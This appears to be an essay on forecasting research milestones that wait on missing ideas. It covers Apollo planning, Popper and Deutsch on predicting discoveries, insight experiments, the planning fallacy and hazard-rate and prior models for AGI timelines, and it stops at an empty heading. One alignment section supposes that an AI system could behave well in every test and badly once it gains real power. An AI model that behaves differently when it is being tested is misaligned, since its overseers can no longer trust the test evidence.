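# Forecasting research milestones that depend on unsolved conceptual problems

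## Milestones limited by engineering and milestones limited by missing ideas

A research milestone is a stated goal of scientific or technical work, such as a new vaccine, a proof of a conjecture or a landing on the Moon. Governments, companies and funders often plan around the date when they expect researchers to reach such a goal. How reliable that date is depends on whether researchers still need money, labour and time or an idea that nobody has had yet.

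Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called progress limited by engineering "grind" and progress limited by missing ideas "insight". They argued that people are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least when they are not working on it themselves, and even video games, which need a lot of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by an absurd margin. Their examples of insight were the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and the P versus NP problem in computer science. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. Armstrong and Sotala did suggest that the Riemann hypothesis, given its age, was probably not on the cusp of a solution. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof of a generalised form of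 it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It is hard to judge whether the forecast was wrong, because "the cusp" has no definite length.

A milestone is engineering-limited if people already know steps that would be enough to reach it, so that its date depends on money, labour, scale and execution. It is insight-limited if at least one necessary idea is missing.

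### A working test

A milestone is engineering-limited if a competent team could list steps today that would be enough to reach it and estimate the cost of each, though the estimates may turn out wrong and the team may later switch to a better list. If one of the steps amounts to "find a way to do this" and nobody knows how, the milestone is insight-limited.

Planners judged the Moon landing to be an engineering problem before the United States committed to it. In February 1961, three months before President Kennedy announced the goal, a NASA committee under George Low concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" and estimated the cost at just under $7 billion through fiscal year 1968. Logsdon, who tells this history in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, thinks Kennedy could hardly have announced a goal with a schedule if large technical unknowns had remained. In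 June, Fleming (1961), in *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, gave a fuller list of the design, construction and crew-training tasks, with their timing, for a first attempt in 1967. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, Fleming's committee had a rocket and a year for each stage: crews in Earth orbit in late 1964, a flight around the Moon in late 1965, and then a direct flight to the surface on a giant rocket called Nova.

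NASA never built the Nova rocket. The crew that landed in 1969 used a different method, in which a small lander leaves a mother ship in lunar orbit and returns to it. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center had recommended that method in 1961 as the simplest and quickest. The planners had plans for more than one way to reach the Moon, so dropping one did not endanger the goal.

Building a larger version of an existing chip factory is limited by engineering. The company that runs the first factory already knows what it needs (site, clean rooms, lithography machines, power, water, trained staff) and has a supplier and a price for nearly every item. Machines may arrive late and permits may stall, but neither problem calls for a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala treated Moore's law, the long-run exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as the extreme case of grind, meaning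 progress through sustained work, because the work of many engineers in many fields averages out into a fairly predictable curve. Those engineers did invent things along the way, but the curve was predictable because it didn't depend on any particular invention.

A proof of P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, is a milestone limited by missing ideas. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that specialists had long regarded as a major step toward it. Yet the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result supplies no technique for the original problem. The proof also made essentially no use of Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had laid out a route to such results. A research programme can resemble a list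 of steps even when nobody can show that the steps suffice.

A commercial fusion plant falls between milestones limited by engineering and those limited by missing ideas. A team can estimate the cost of the buildings and turbines, but not yet the cost of a reactor wall that survives years of neutron bombardment and is cheap enough for the plant to sell its electricity at a profit.

### Goals that mix the two, and goals that change

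Most real goals resemble the fusion plant. One missing idea makes the whole goal insight-limited, however many planned steps surround it, so a plan that is 95% complete may be almost useless for predicting the date. Armstrong and Sotala found this mistake often in forecasts of human-level AI. Some forecasters reasoned that such AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in operations per second or a similar measure. This argument treats the goal as pure grind, and it holds only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, which many had not tried to do.

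In their view, AI faced a further difficulty because nobody could say which insights were missing, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was a clearly stated claim that lacked only a proof. The expected wait would be shorter if any one of several different insights would be enough, since only the first would have to arrive, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this.

A goal limited by missing ideas can also become one limited by engineering. Johannes Kepler wrote one of the earliest stories of a journey to the Moon, published in 1634, and had to use supernatural travel because he knew of nothing that could propel a vehicle through airless space. By 1898 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had derived the fundamental laws of rocketry. In 1948 H. E. Ross read the British Interplanetary Society a paper on the technical requirements of a landing. As late as 1959, flights to lunar distances still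 involved so many unknowns that NASA's engineers wanted a spacecraft equally useful in Earth orbit, in case lunar flights proved impractical. That December a NASA committee chose liquid hydrogen, then untested in combination with liquid oxygen, as the fuel for the upper stages of the Saturn rockets. Logsdon doubts that, without that decision, experts would have offered Kennedy a landing by 1967.

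From then on, the expected landing date depended on the budget. NASA's long-range plan of early 1960 assumed that spending would peak at about $1.6 billion a year, and it apparently put the landing in the mid-1970s. After Kennedy's decision, the agency's budget for fiscal 1967 was almost $5 billion. James Webb, the head of NASA, described in a letter how bringing key test flights forward by six to twelve months could move the landing to late 1966, though the schedule would be extremely tight. Nobody could have made a similar estimate for the Riemann hypothesis, because more money would pay for more people to work on it but would not provide a basis for revising the date.

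In mathematics, a milestone limited by a missing idea can become one limited by engineering in an afternoon, when somebody finds the argument. Putting that argument into a proof assistant (software, such as Lean, that checks every logical step) is then mostly labour. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Terence Tao recruited volunteers to formalise a proof. He could divide the work among them because he and three colleagues had already found the proof.

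Even a major conceptual breakthrough could take many years to have its full effect, because developers must fit a new algorithm to existing hardware and infrastructure (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A forecast for a mixed goal therefore has to include both the wait for the idea and the time for the engineering that follows.

### What a forecast of a date is

The Langley engineers expected a first Moon landing in March 1966, with a possible attempt the previous November. That forecast doesn't include the probability of a later landing, such as one in 1969. A full forecast is a probability distribution over all possible dates, including "never". For example, a forecaster in 1961 might have given a landing a 10% chance by 1966, 50% by 1969 and 90% by 1975. The median of this forecast is 1969, the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. To compare 95 predictions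 of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce each one to a single median date. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and a reader can't tell from the medians alone who was nearly certain and who was guessing.

A researcher can be confident that a claim is true without knowing when someone will prove it. In November 2026, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He said he had no idea whether a proof would come the next day or in a year.

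The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen gets a penalty of 0.81, while someone who gave 60% gets 0.36. Because the difference is squared, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A single miss proves little, since events with a 10% chance do happen, but an outcome in the far tail of a forecast distribution is evidence against the forecaster's judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example from 2021, when forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The actual score, 50.3%, was in the far tail of their distributions. Long-range forecasts are harder to learn from because the outcome may not be known for decades.

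Forecasters get a starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. For a rocket, the class might be earlier large aerospace projects, with their usual delays. Disputes about a forecast are often really about which class to use. As Armstrong and Sotala describe his reasoning, the futurist Ray Kurzweil placed AI among the exponential trends of computing and concluded that it would follow a similar curve. Someone who placed it among unsolved scientific problems would have started from a very different probability. Conceptual breakthroughs also have a small reference class. The *International AI Safety Report* describes them as rare, with too little data to forecast them by extending past trends.

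The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone solves a problem, given that it is still unsolved. If the rate is a steady 2%, the chance of a solution within the next ten years is about 18%, even if the problem has already stood for a century. For an engineering project, the probability of completion is instead concentrated around the end of the schedule. In 1962, the chance of a Moon landing that year was zero because the rocket did not exist. The hazard rate for an unsolved problem can also change, for instance when researchers acquire a new tool.

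### What "solved" can mean

A forecast also needs an agreed finishing line, and people use the word "solved" for at least three.

A result is established when there is no reasonable doubt that it holds, and understood when people can explain why it holds and use the reason elsewhere. Fortnow describes the difference in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he worked through a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked him for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

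AI has made the gap between checking a proof and understanding it a practical concern. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it, having other mathematicians digest it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI tools speed up the early stages most, and he warns that mathematicians may soon have a checked proof of an important theorem that nobody can explain. In September 2026, he and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared that mathematics aims at "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as solutions (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He wrote that what counts as understanding has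 always shifted, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any one person to absorb. His point concerns who has to understand a proof, but a proof can still be checked without being understood.

The remaining sense is that something works in practice. In autumn 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The refutation comes with a faster algorithm, but in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the methods that working software already uses. He also argues that AI now delivers most of the practical benefits people once hoped for from a proof that P = NP, even though the question is still open.

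### Alignment and its two timelines

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is unusually hard to define when this problem would be solved. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts it as solved if people build superintelligent AI agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have not lost control to AI systems acting against human intentions. People could also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by using them only for tasks where that is safe. Carlsmith sets aside stricter standards, such as safety for the most powerful systems anyone could ever build, or safety that lasts forever. He expects people to tackle those later with help from AI systems they have already made safe. Two researchers with the same expectations about progress could therefore give dates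 for "solving alignment" that are decades apart because they define it differently.

Above all, alignment has to work in practice, and on that point the comparison with rockets is not reassuring. A faulty engine usually fails on the test stand, where engineers can see the fault and repair it, but an AI system might behave well in every test and badly once it has real power. A good test record would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave with that power. Developers would want to understand why it behaves well, or have some other way to establish that it will continue to.

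A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Such forecasts are already uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, leaves open whether progress under current methods will run into natural limits by the end of the decade. An alignment timeline is a forecast of when alignment methods adequate to that level of ability will exist, and it often goes unstated. A company that expects to train a system of a given ability in 2028 and promises adequate safety methods by then has an alignment timeline of 2028, even if nobody there has written it down. If its researchers can list the steps and estimate their cost, the date depends on money and execution, as NASA's did. If they cannot, it depends on the hazard rate for finding a missing idea, which they have probably never estimated. Anyone assessing a plan that gives alignment a date should therefore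 check whether it assumes that a missing idea will arrive by then.

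## Can a new idea be predicted? Philosophical arguments and laboratory tests

When the date of a milestone depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a forecaster might try to predict the idea, but several philosophers have argued that this is impossible in principle. Psychologists have tested the more modest possibility that people working on a problem can sense when they are close to a solution.

### Popper's argument

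Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, aimed his argument at historicism, his name for the view that social science can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. Marxism was his main example. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he had developed its main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In his 1957 preface he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps:

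1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that a theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing a mistaken aim.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by arguing that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, a physicist who could derive next year's theory now would already have it.

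Popper defended this argument at greater length in *The Open Universe* (1982). The French mathematician Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knows the exact state of the world and calculates everything that will follow. Popper supposed that such a calculator tries to predict its own state an hour from now. It has to describe its starting state and then everything it will do during the hour, including the work of calculating. Producing that description takes time, so the calculator finishes only when the hour is over, too late to predict anything. Popper held that the same is true of a society of scientists trying to predict its own results.

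Popper argued that even an outside observer would need superhuman powers to predict reliably what another person will discover, because the observer would have to know nearly everything relevant that the person knows. Announcing the prediction could also change the outcome, which he called the Oedipus effect. He also considered an observer who predicts only the shapes of the letters a scientist will write, without understanding them. That observer could write the letters down now, so the theory would already exist.

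The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, called it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future. Takács traces the argument to two papers Popper published in 1950 and considers it a stronger case against determinism than quantum mechanics. But according to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper denied only that anyone inside the world can *completely* predict the growth of knowledge. His argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts such as giving a conjecture a 30% chance of being proved within ten years.

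### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's objection to probabilities

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, what a rim, spokes and a hub would be, and then realises that this explanation was itself the invention, so nobody will invent the wheel in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because predicting a concept requires spelling it out. He restricted the claim to radically new concepts, so it doesn't cover inventions that people can describe by combining ideas they already have.

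In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguished prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He extended the argument to probabilities, pointing out that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had not thought of them at all. He therefore rejected the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has about a 50% chance of surviving this century. The outcome depends on knowledge that people have yet to create, so in Deutsch's view nobody can list the possibilities or assign them probabilities. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes a similar case about new goods and services. Aaronson later used Deutsch's argument in discussing open mathematical problems.

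Deutsch's version of the argument is the most serious for research forecasts, because he denies that the probability of a new idea means anything. A forecaster can agree with Popper and MacIntyre that the content of an idea is unpredictable and still give a probability that someone will have it.

### Predicting that an idea will arrive

The philosopher Peter Urbach argued in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?*, that none of them is. One gap in Popper's refutation lies between its first and third steps, because knowledge may influence history strongly without influencing every part of it. For example, the number of 70-year-olds in a country thirty years from now depends mostly on how many 40-year-olds live there today. Popper accepted this limit and said that his argument covered only developments that new knowledge might affect. Research milestones are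 obviously among those developments, so the limit doesn't help much in forecasting them.

A more useful reply is that predicting what an idea will be differs from predicting that some solution will arrive. The problem for MacIntyre's forecaster came from naming the wheel. A more cautious forecaster could have said that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that now takes ten. That prediction specifies the task but not the method. A critic of Popper writing for Mises Wire makes the same point about television, arguing that someone could have foreseen the general idea of it without knowing how to build a set.

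BBVA OpenMind quotes the English clergyman Francis Godwin, who wrote in a book published in 1638 that people would one day "flie from place to place in the ayre". He was right, but he had no idea how they would do it, and his prediction gave no indication of when. The first balloon carried people 145 years later, and the Wright brothers flew 265 years later.

Mathematics offers a clearer case, because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish without knowing any of its steps. By any given date, somebody will have proved P ≠ NP, somebody will have proved P = NP, or nobody will have proved either (perhaps because somebody has shown that the usual axioms cannot settle the question). Listing these outcomes requires no new concepts, so Deutsch's objection has much less force here. It has more force when the question is what physicists will be working on in 2100, since the answer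 may involve concepts that don't exist yet.

Forecasters can also predict how often new ideas appear. A patent office can estimate next year's applications without knowing what anyone will invent, and someone could similarly count how many problems of a certain kind mathematicians solve in a decade.

Much of the philosophers' argument still holds. Until someone has the idea, nobody can estimate the cost or schedule of the work that follows from it. Forecasters also have to choose between detail and safety. "Some cure will exist eventually" is a safer forecast than "a vaccine by 2035", but it is less useful to a planner.

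Deutsch's objection also applies to the rate at which people solve problems, because that rate depends on their methods, and those methods depend on ideas that nobody can predict. Someone estimating in 2010 how quickly mathematicians would settle famous conjectures would have needed a view on AI systems that did not yet exist. A probability for a well-defined event can therefore be meaningful and still rest on a guess about future research tools.

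The critic at Mises Wire observes that logic alone cannot show that there will be any new knowledge. Popper had to assume that knowledge would keep growing, which is itself a very general forecast about history.

### The feeling of getting warmer

People working on a problem might still sense that the answer is near, even if they cannot say what it is. If that sense were reliable, they could predict when the problem would be solved, even though outsiders could not.

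In 1986, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe ran two studies of whether people can predict their own insights. In the first, people ranked a set of insight problems (puzzles whose answer tends to come all at once) by how likely they were to solve them. They also ranked trivia questions they could not answer immediately by how likely they were to remember the answers later. The trivia rankings predicted reasonably well what people later remembered, but the puzzle rankings had no detectable relation to which puzzles they solved. In the second study, people rated how close they felt to a solution on a ten-point scale, updating the rating every ten seconds. On 78% of the puzzles and anagrams they got right, the rating rose by no more than one point before the answer came. Ratings climbed more steadily before wrong answers.

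Neither study included problems that people solve step by step. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave 26 volunteers five such problems and five insight problems. One step-by-step problem was to measure out exactly 77 ounces of water using containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. Another was to move a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In one insight problem, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs, divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise. In another, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. The answer is day 59.

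Every 15 seconds, the volunteers gave a "warmth rating" by marking how near they felt to the solution on a short line from "cold" to "hot". Nineteen people gave usable data. Their ratings rose more gradually on the step-by-step problems, but the difference was modest. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the rise in two ways and found correlations with problem type of 0.26 and 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They called both results statistically significant, but the second narrowly misses the usual threshold, with a t value of 1.63 when a one-sided test with 19 people requires about 1.73.

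The second experiment is better evidence. Metcalfe and Wiebe recruited 73 psychology students and replaced the step-by-step puzzles with exercises from a school algebra textbook, such as factoring 16y² − 40yz + 25z². They picked insight problems that needed as little work as possible beyond the insight. The experimenter discarded any problem that a student already knew or solved at once, until the student had five unsolved problems of each kind. Students ranked the problems in each set by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and gave a probability for each. They then had four minutes per problem, again marking their warmth every 15 seconds.

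Thirty-nine students gave usable warmth ratings. Their ratings rose gradually in the last minute before they solved an algebra problem, but hardly rose before they solved an insight problem. With insight problems, students felt little closer to the answer 15 seconds before finding it than a minute before. This time the correlations were 0.35 and 0.32, both well past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

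The students' predictions before they started are just as relevant to forecasting:

| | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success students gave | 59% | 73% |
| Share they solved | 34% | 55% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking and that student's results | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between the group's success rates and a student's results | 0.77 | 0.60 |

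Students were overconfident about both kinds of problem. They seemed somewhat more overconfident about the insight problems, but Metcalfe and Wiebe describe that result as fairly weak. The two correlations for insight problems differed much more. A student's own judgment was nearly useless for predicting which problems that student would solve, while the share of all students who solved each problem was a good predictor. (Each student's own result made up about 2% of that share, too little to explain the difference.) Past frequencies therefore predicted insight even though the people having the insights could not, which gives some support to the reply to Popper.

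### Doubts about the warmth measure

Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no clear criterion for insight problems. They had also left out some puzzles that earlier participants described as "grind-out-the-solution" problems. They proposed using the warmth ratings as the criterion, so that a problem would count as an insight problem for someone whose ratings stayed flat and then jumped. But the main finding would then be true by definition, and no later experiment could test it.

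Most later researchers have instead asked people whether they had an "Aha!" moment, and the two measures often disagree. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed 51 people short videos of 32 magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done. Warmth ratings did not differ between the tricks people said they had solved by insight and the others.

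Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, also found little agreement between reported insights and sudden jumps in warmth. They gave 80 students 20 verbal insight problems, with a minute for each. Students who reported more insights also had more sudden jumps, but the correlation was only 0.08 when the measures were compared problem by problem. Students reported an insight after 76% of sudden jumps and 51% of gradual rises, which suggests slightly more agreement than the correlation does. The data are also thin, because only 180 of the 631 correct answers could be used. Most came too quickly for two warmth ratings.

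Laukkonen and Tangen propose that people can feel steady progress while following a wrong approach, then suddenly see the mistake and the answer. They conclude that the warmth measure misses many insights and prefer to ask people directly whether they had one. For forecasting, though, warmth is the more relevant measure, because it records whether solvers sense that an answer is near. Their criticism implies that a rising rating may have nothing to do with the eventual solution. A wrong approach can also delay a solution. In *Mental fixation and metacognitive predictions of insight in creative problem solving* (2015), participants solved fewer word puzzles after seeing cues designed to fix their minds on unhelpful associations.

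Asking for a rating every ten or fifteen seconds can also miss what happens in between. Laukkonen and Tangen therefore proposed using a dynamometer, a device that measures grip strength. The solver rests a hand on it, squeezes harder as the answer seems to get closer, and squeezes with full force at an "Aha!" moment. *Getting a grip on insight* (Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that used this method. Answers that came with stronger feelings of insight were more likely to be right, at least for problems that people solve without conscious steps. Participants also unintentionally squeezed harder when the feeling was stronger, and their squeeze force also predicted accuracy. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) reviews several earlier studies in which answers that people attributed to insight were more often correct.

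The feeling of insight can help solvers judge whether an answer is right, but it arrives with the answer, so it can't help anyone predict when the answer will come.

### Known steps are misjudged too

Algebra students could feel themselves making progress, but people who know all the steps of a job still misjudge how long it will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. People expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late.

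Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses to predict when they would submit them. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave estimates that averaged 48.6 days, which was still too short. The averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later.

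A thesis is an unusual task, so in a second study Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within a week. School assignments took an average of 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, took 9.2 days against 5.0. Students were 74% sure of meeting their predicted dates for the assignments, but met only 37% of them. The students reported their own completion dates, unlike in the thesis study, where the course coordinator recorded them.

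To find out why, the researchers had another group think aloud while making predictions. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 7% concerned past experience, and 3% concerned possible obstacles. In a further experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their predictions to relevant past experience. People predicting when someone else would finish overestimated how long the work would take.

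Later studies cited in *Backward planning* found the same bias beyond these students, in personal, academic and work tasks. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

These errors are large, but they are easier to correct than the errors people made about insight problems. Students who predicted longer times than other students usually did take longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A supervisor who knew that theses take about 1.6 times as long as students predict could have corrected the average error quite well. No such correction would have helped with the rankings of insight problems, because they contained almost no information. The comparison is loose, since one experiment measured completion dates and the other measured success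 within four minutes, but it suggests that forecasts of engineering work can be useful even when they are badly biased.

### From minutes to decades

Metcalfe and Wiebe used small puzzles as a model of scientific insight, following a suggestion by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson. The model leaves out a lot, because the experimenter knew the answer to every puzzle and the solvers already had the concepts they needed, such as the idea of splitting a rope lengthwise. Researchers, by contrast, may be looking for an answer that doesn't exist. For many centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, from his other axioms. No such derivation is possible, so any mathematician who felt close to one was mistaken.

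An open problem also lacks the best predictor from the laboratory, which is how many people have already solved the problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe could count the students who had solved the rope puzzle, but nobody has solved an open problem, so a forecaster has to use a reference class of other problems.

In another respect, long problems may be easier to forecast than puzzles. Someone stuck on the rope puzzle has nothing to show until the answer comes, whereas mathematicians publish partial results for decades and argue about what remains. A famous conjecture may also need many insights with much ordinary work between them, so progress on it could be more visible than progress on a puzzle chosen to need only one. But visible progress can mislead, as rising warmth did before wrong answers in Metcalfe's study, and it can be on a route that the eventual proof doesn't take, as with Geometric Complexity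 Theory. To find out how often this happens, we would need to compare records of how close researchers felt over many years with the dates when solutions came.

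## Probability models for work that waits on ideas

In Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment, the share of students who solved a puzzle was a far better predictor of a student's success than the student's own hunch. Forecasters of research milestones can likewise use past frequencies to estimate the probability of finishing before a deadline.

Suppose a project has to finish within ten years and still lacks four ideas, each with an average wait of five years. The five-year average is an assumption, although people have measured such rates for mathematical conjectures. If separate teams can look for all four ideas at once, the project has a 56% chance of meeting its deadline. If each idea has to build on the one before, the chance is 14%. An engineering project with the same average duration would have a much narrower range of likely finishing dates.

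### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters of engineering work often have a record they can extend, such as the falling price of a component. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

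y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n is the shock, whose typical size is K. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. The older method fits a straight line through the record and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from that line.

To forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it τ years ahead. The result can be wrong because of new shocks, whose combined squared size grows in proportion to τ. It can also be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the drift, and that mistake repeats every year, so its square grows with τ²/m. The expected squared error, in units of K², is:

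(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor is there because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so the typical error is √60, or about 7.7 times a typical yearly shock. With 33 yearly changes, it is about 3.7 times. Even with an endless record, it would be 3.2 times, because nobody can know the next ten years' shocks.

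Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tend to follow good years. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the record well. Beyond about eleven years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

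They also forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. They gave a 5% chance that the price would still be at least $0.82 in 2030. Their figures imply a median of about $0.15 for 2030, with a wide range around it.

This success partly reflects the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known that nuclear power would be one of them. Switching to the main alternative, experience curves, which predict cost from the total amount produced so far, would not necessarily help. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

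A cost forecast also implies a date. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a typical shock of 0.24, so a tenfold fall takes 4.6 years on average. Over that time the shocks add up to about 0.24 × √4.6 = 0.51. That is roughly one year's progress, so the date is typically off by about a year. Allowing for runs of good and bad years brings the typical error closer to a year and a half.

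### Waiting for one idea

The simplest model of a missing idea has a constant hazard rate. If the average wait is five years, the rate is 0.2 per year, and the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−t/5). The chance of finding it is therefore 86.5% within ten years, and 18% in any given year if it is still missing when the year begins. Half of such ideas are found within 3.5 years, but a few take long enough to raise the average to five.

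A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting makes no difference to the time that remains. Suppose researchers have searched for s years without success. The chance that they will still be searching t years later is:

e^(−(s + t)/5) ÷ e^(−s/5) = e^(−t/5)

The s cancels, so after ten years of failure, researchers should still expect to wait another five years, just as someone who has rolled a die ten times without getting a six is no closer to getting one.

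The typical error is also much larger than for a trend. The standard deviation of a memoryless wait, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the average, equals the average. If the average wait for an idea is 4.6 years, the standard deviation is also 4.6 years, compared with 1 to 1.5 years for the tenfold fall in transistor costs.

Real research may not be memoryless. The chance of success each year should rise if researchers rule out wrong approaches as they go, and fall if they try the most promising approaches first.

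### When nobody knows the rate

A forecaster rarely knows the hazard rate, but a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) developed a rule for using this evidence to estimate when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do and relied mainly on the fact that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success.

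His starting point was a rule by Laplace, who treated each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). Applied to the 64 years of AI research up to 2020, it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which Davidson considered absurd. He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, that the forecaster chooses:

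chance in the next trial = 1/(n + 1/f)

For AGI, Davidson's central choice was f = 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

Under this rule, the median remaining wait gets longer with every failure. It rose from 299 years in 1956 to 363 in 2020, one year for each year of failure. The effect is proportionally larger if the forecaster started out optimistic. Someone who gave one of the four ideas in the example a 1/5 chance in its first year would give it only 1/15 after ten years of failure. With a constant hazard, the chance would still be 18%.

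The choice of f affects the result more than the choice of rule does. Davidson thought values between 1/1000 and 1/100 reasonable, which give probabilities from 1.5% to 8.9%. He based this range on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, though he called all these arguments fairly weak. The result also depends on how a trial is defined. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he counted increases in computing power. His overall estimate was 8%.

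Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. In response, a user of the forum LessWrong called the approach useless because research has no clear-cut first trial. Davidson had partly answered this objection by choosing f to match a judgment about a longer period, though forecasters still have to make that judgment. For example, f = 1/300 means about a 25% chance in the first hundred years, and a forecaster who switches from yearly to monthly trials can choose a new f that preserves that 25%.

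Davidson acknowledged a more serious limitation. The rule ignores evidence about how close researchers are to success, so it treats a field that has just produced a major advance like one that has been stuck for decades.

### Counting insights

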